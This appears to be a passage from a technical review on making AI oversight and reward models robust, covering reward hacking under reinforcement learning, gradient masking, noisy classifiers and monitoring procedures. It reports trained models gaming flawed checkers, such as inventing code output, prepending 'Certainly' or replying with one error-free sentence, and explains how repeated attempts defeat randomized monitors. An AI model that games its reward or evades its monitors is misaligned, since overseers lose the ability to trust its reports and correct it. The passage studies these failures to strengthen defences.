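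Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how this depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified setting, they prove that the gain in true reward $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers. $K$ limits how far the trained model may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit slowly, from $3.9\sigma$ at $pM=1{,}000$ to $5.4\sigma$ with a thousand times as much data.

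The proof allows the trained model to use the comparisons directly, so the limit holds for any reward model design, and adding normalization layers could not raise it. But the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a reward model cannot generalise from one answer to a similar one. A better architecture might help where such generalisation is possible. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller imitations, the predicted relationship still fitted very well.

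Current reward models make many errors that a model could learn to exploit during training. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and an answer written to exploit the reward model. They preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. When the exploit was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

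An average like this is a poor predictor of what training will do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that contained one deliberate flaw. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write code and invent its output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to the start of its answers, and its working stayed mostly correct. Accuracy levelled off early because nearly every answer earned full reward, which left the model little to learn from.

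In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final result was worse, probably because the checker consistently pushed the model in one direction. Similarly, a brain-like layer could lower an oversight model's average error but make the model easier to exploit.

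### Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient

Gradient masking is especially misleading in an oversight model. PGD needs to know how the score changes as the input changes. Reinforcement learning needs only the score, as its basic formula shows:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[R(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)\big]$$

The trained model has parameters $\phi$ and gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\phi(y)$. The gradient on the right is the trained model's. The oversight model contributes only the number $R(y)$, so the oversight model's own gradient could be zero, random or undefined without affecting the calculation.

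Saturation doesn't protect it either, unless it is complete. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and rescales their scores. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give the formula:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

The algorithm makes answer $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) give $A_i$ values of about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Scores of (0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90) give almost the same values, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores. This division is a form of normalization, and it amplifies the small differences that a saturated oversight model leaves between scores. The learning signal disappears only when every score in the group is identical.

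Rounding an oversight model's score to two decimal places would therefore stop PGD completely, but training against the score could still use the difference between 0.90 and 0.91. The oversight model would pass every gradient-based test and still have all its errors. Training also provides many chances to find those errors, since even Egashira and colleagues' small runs each involved scoring 128,000 answers.

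*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this gap between the two kinds of test. Tiwari and colleagues studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. In the gradient attack, they searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tried the tokens on new problems. Separately, they trained a small language model using only the reward models' scores.

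| Reward model | Score of flawed solutions, before and after the gradient attack | Score after reinforcement learning | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 → 0.92 | above 0.8 | at most about 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

The Qwen model resisted the gradient attack but failed completely under reinforcement learning. The trained model had learned to reply with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistake, so it received the maximum score.

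This isn't evidence that the Qwen model masks its gradients. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its weakest step. The gradient attack also had to leave the flawed steps in place, while reinforcement learning could replace the whole answer. But the result shows that surviving a gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe to use in training, and people could make the same mistake of trusting a model that does mask its gradients. A more direct test would be to add winner-take-all layers to a reward model and run both attacks on it.

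Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find answers that a reward model overrated, and compared this with an attack that swaps words for synonyms. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the errors that reinforcement learning found in three leading reward models, but only 13% to 20% of those from word swapping. One reward model overrated answers that just repeated the question, and another overrated text without punctuation.

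### Gain control on the score

Researchers have tested something like gain control on the reward model's output, though not inside the model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter language model with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed only how they processed the reward model's scores. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model, correcting for answer length.

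With raw scores, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation didn't help, and the model won only 0.03%. Subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the difference through a sigmoid raised the win rate to 70.8%. Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum did nearly as well, at 67.0%. The improvement seems to have come from capping the reward, since dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cap it.

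The sigmoid weakens the incentive to keep chasing extreme scores, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, because an overrated answer still scores higher than a better one. Fu and colleagues report that it has little effect on the best result reached during training and helps less under GRPO than under PPO. They attribute this difference to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Extreme scores destabilise the critic, and GRPO doesn't have one. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within the group, which may undo some of the saturation.

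### Noise under repeated trials

Neuronal noise produced most of VOneNet's gain in adversarial robustness, so a designer might want to add it to an oversight model, but an attacker can weaken this defence by trying repeatedly. Suppose a noisy classifier catches a particular bad output 90% of the time, with independent noise on each attempt. The chance that it catches all of ten attempts is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give the general form $p^N$, where $p$ is the chance of catching one attempt and $N$ is the number of attempts. They confirmed on CIFAR-10 that a randomized defence loses accuracy with each repeat, while the same defence with fixed noise does not.

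The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 90% chance of being caught. The 90% could instead be an average over outputs that differ in how easy they are to catch. A classifier that always catches half of the bad outputs and catches the other half 80% of the time also averages 90%, but its chance of catching all ten attempts at a randomly chosen bad output is 55%. If it always catches nine outputs in ten and always misses the tenth, that chance stays at 90% however many attempts are made. However, an attacker will look for outputs that the classifier tends to miss rather than pick at random.

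Noise doesn't stop optimisation either. If noise flips a share $q$ of an oversight model's pass-or-fail verdicts, an answer whose original verdict is $r$ (1 for pass, 0 for fail) earns an average reward of $q+(1-2q)r$. With $q=0.1$, an answer that the oversight model wrongly accepts still earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for one it rejects. The model being trained can learn the exploit from that difference, though more slowly.

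Training on correct answers tolerates random noise for the same reason. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that flipping the results for a whole group of answers 20% of the time lowered the score on a programming task by less than 1 point, a drop smaller than the uncertainty. Flipping 10% of results individually, as noise inside an oversight model would, lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. Their experiments did not include persistent blind spots, which an optimiser exploits.

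Noise also lowers clean accuracy, as it did in VOneNet. In a classifier with a fixed false-alarm rate, this means more missed detections. Suppose harmless outputs score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of harmless outputs and catches 82% of harmful ones. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the threshold must rise to 4.37 to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the classifier then catches only 40% of harmful outputs. Averaging several runs would recover much of the loss, but it would also remove much of the randomness.

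Training with noise and then keeping the noise constant is probably better. Lucas and colleagues did this with three randomized defences and attacked them with PGD. Two were about as robust as before. The third fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between only two noise patterns raised it to 83%. VOneNet's benefit also came mostly from training with noise.

### A decision procedure

The decision depends on what kind of input the oversight model reads and what it must withstand. If it reads only text, no evidence justifies using a brain-like layer outside an experiment. If it reads images and faces noise or blur but no attacker, a brain-like front end is worth testing. If people will attack the oversight model, or another model will train on its score, robustness to image corruption is not a reason to trust it.

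The next step is to set the same false-alarm rate for every design before comparing them, because any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs. For its earlier system, Anthropic tried many thresholds and chose those that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under set limits (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). That system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues' newer one flags 0.05%.

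Even a 0.05% false-positive rate is high when harmful outputs are rare. If 100 outputs in a million are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them, it also flags about 500 harmless ones, so only 15% of the outputs it flags are harmful. A reward model has no threshold, so a fair comparison is between reward models with equal accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, after the same amount of training against each.

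The brain-like version then has to beat the alternatives using the same amount of compute. For images, the alternatives are adversarial training and varied training data. For reward models, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the overrated answers they had found to the training data, each paired with a better answer, and retrained. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could then train against the reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly. This took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

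Another option is to give the classifier more context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with a classifier that checks both together. Hired testers then found serious vulnerabilities at roughly half the previous rate, but the difference could be due to chance, since they found only 2 in the new system and would have found about 4 at the old rate.

The adaptive tests should include the checks for gradient masking, but the essential test for a reward model is reinforcement learning, which Tiwari and colleagues recommend before deployment. The tester trains a small language model on the score alone and measures the true quality of its answers independently, using known solutions or human review, for example. If the score rises and quality doesn't, the reward model has failed, regardless of the PGD results. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies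 that tested a defence against exploitable errors in this way, each on one task or a few models, so a single success shouldn't inspire much confidence.

A classifier that uses random noise needs a further check. Carlini and colleagues point out that an input that fools such a defence under a moderate number of noise draws will often fool it under new ones. A huge number of possible draws therefore doesn't make the defence correspondingly hard to break. People should also test the system with deliberate attacks. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifier system, and none found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

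The operator has to keep monitoring the oversight model after deployment because its errors change as the model it oversees improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. The operator should regularly compare the oversight model's scores with a trusted check on recent outputs. Random samples are enough to track a reward model's average quality but not to find rare harms. If reviewers read 300 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, about 1% of unflagged outputs could still be harmful, so reviewers should also read outputs that score just below the threshold.

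When the score and the trusted check diverge during training, the operator should stop, return to an earlier version of the trained model and repair the oversight model. Using the trusted check occasionally may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect checker at every tenth step rescued training that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).
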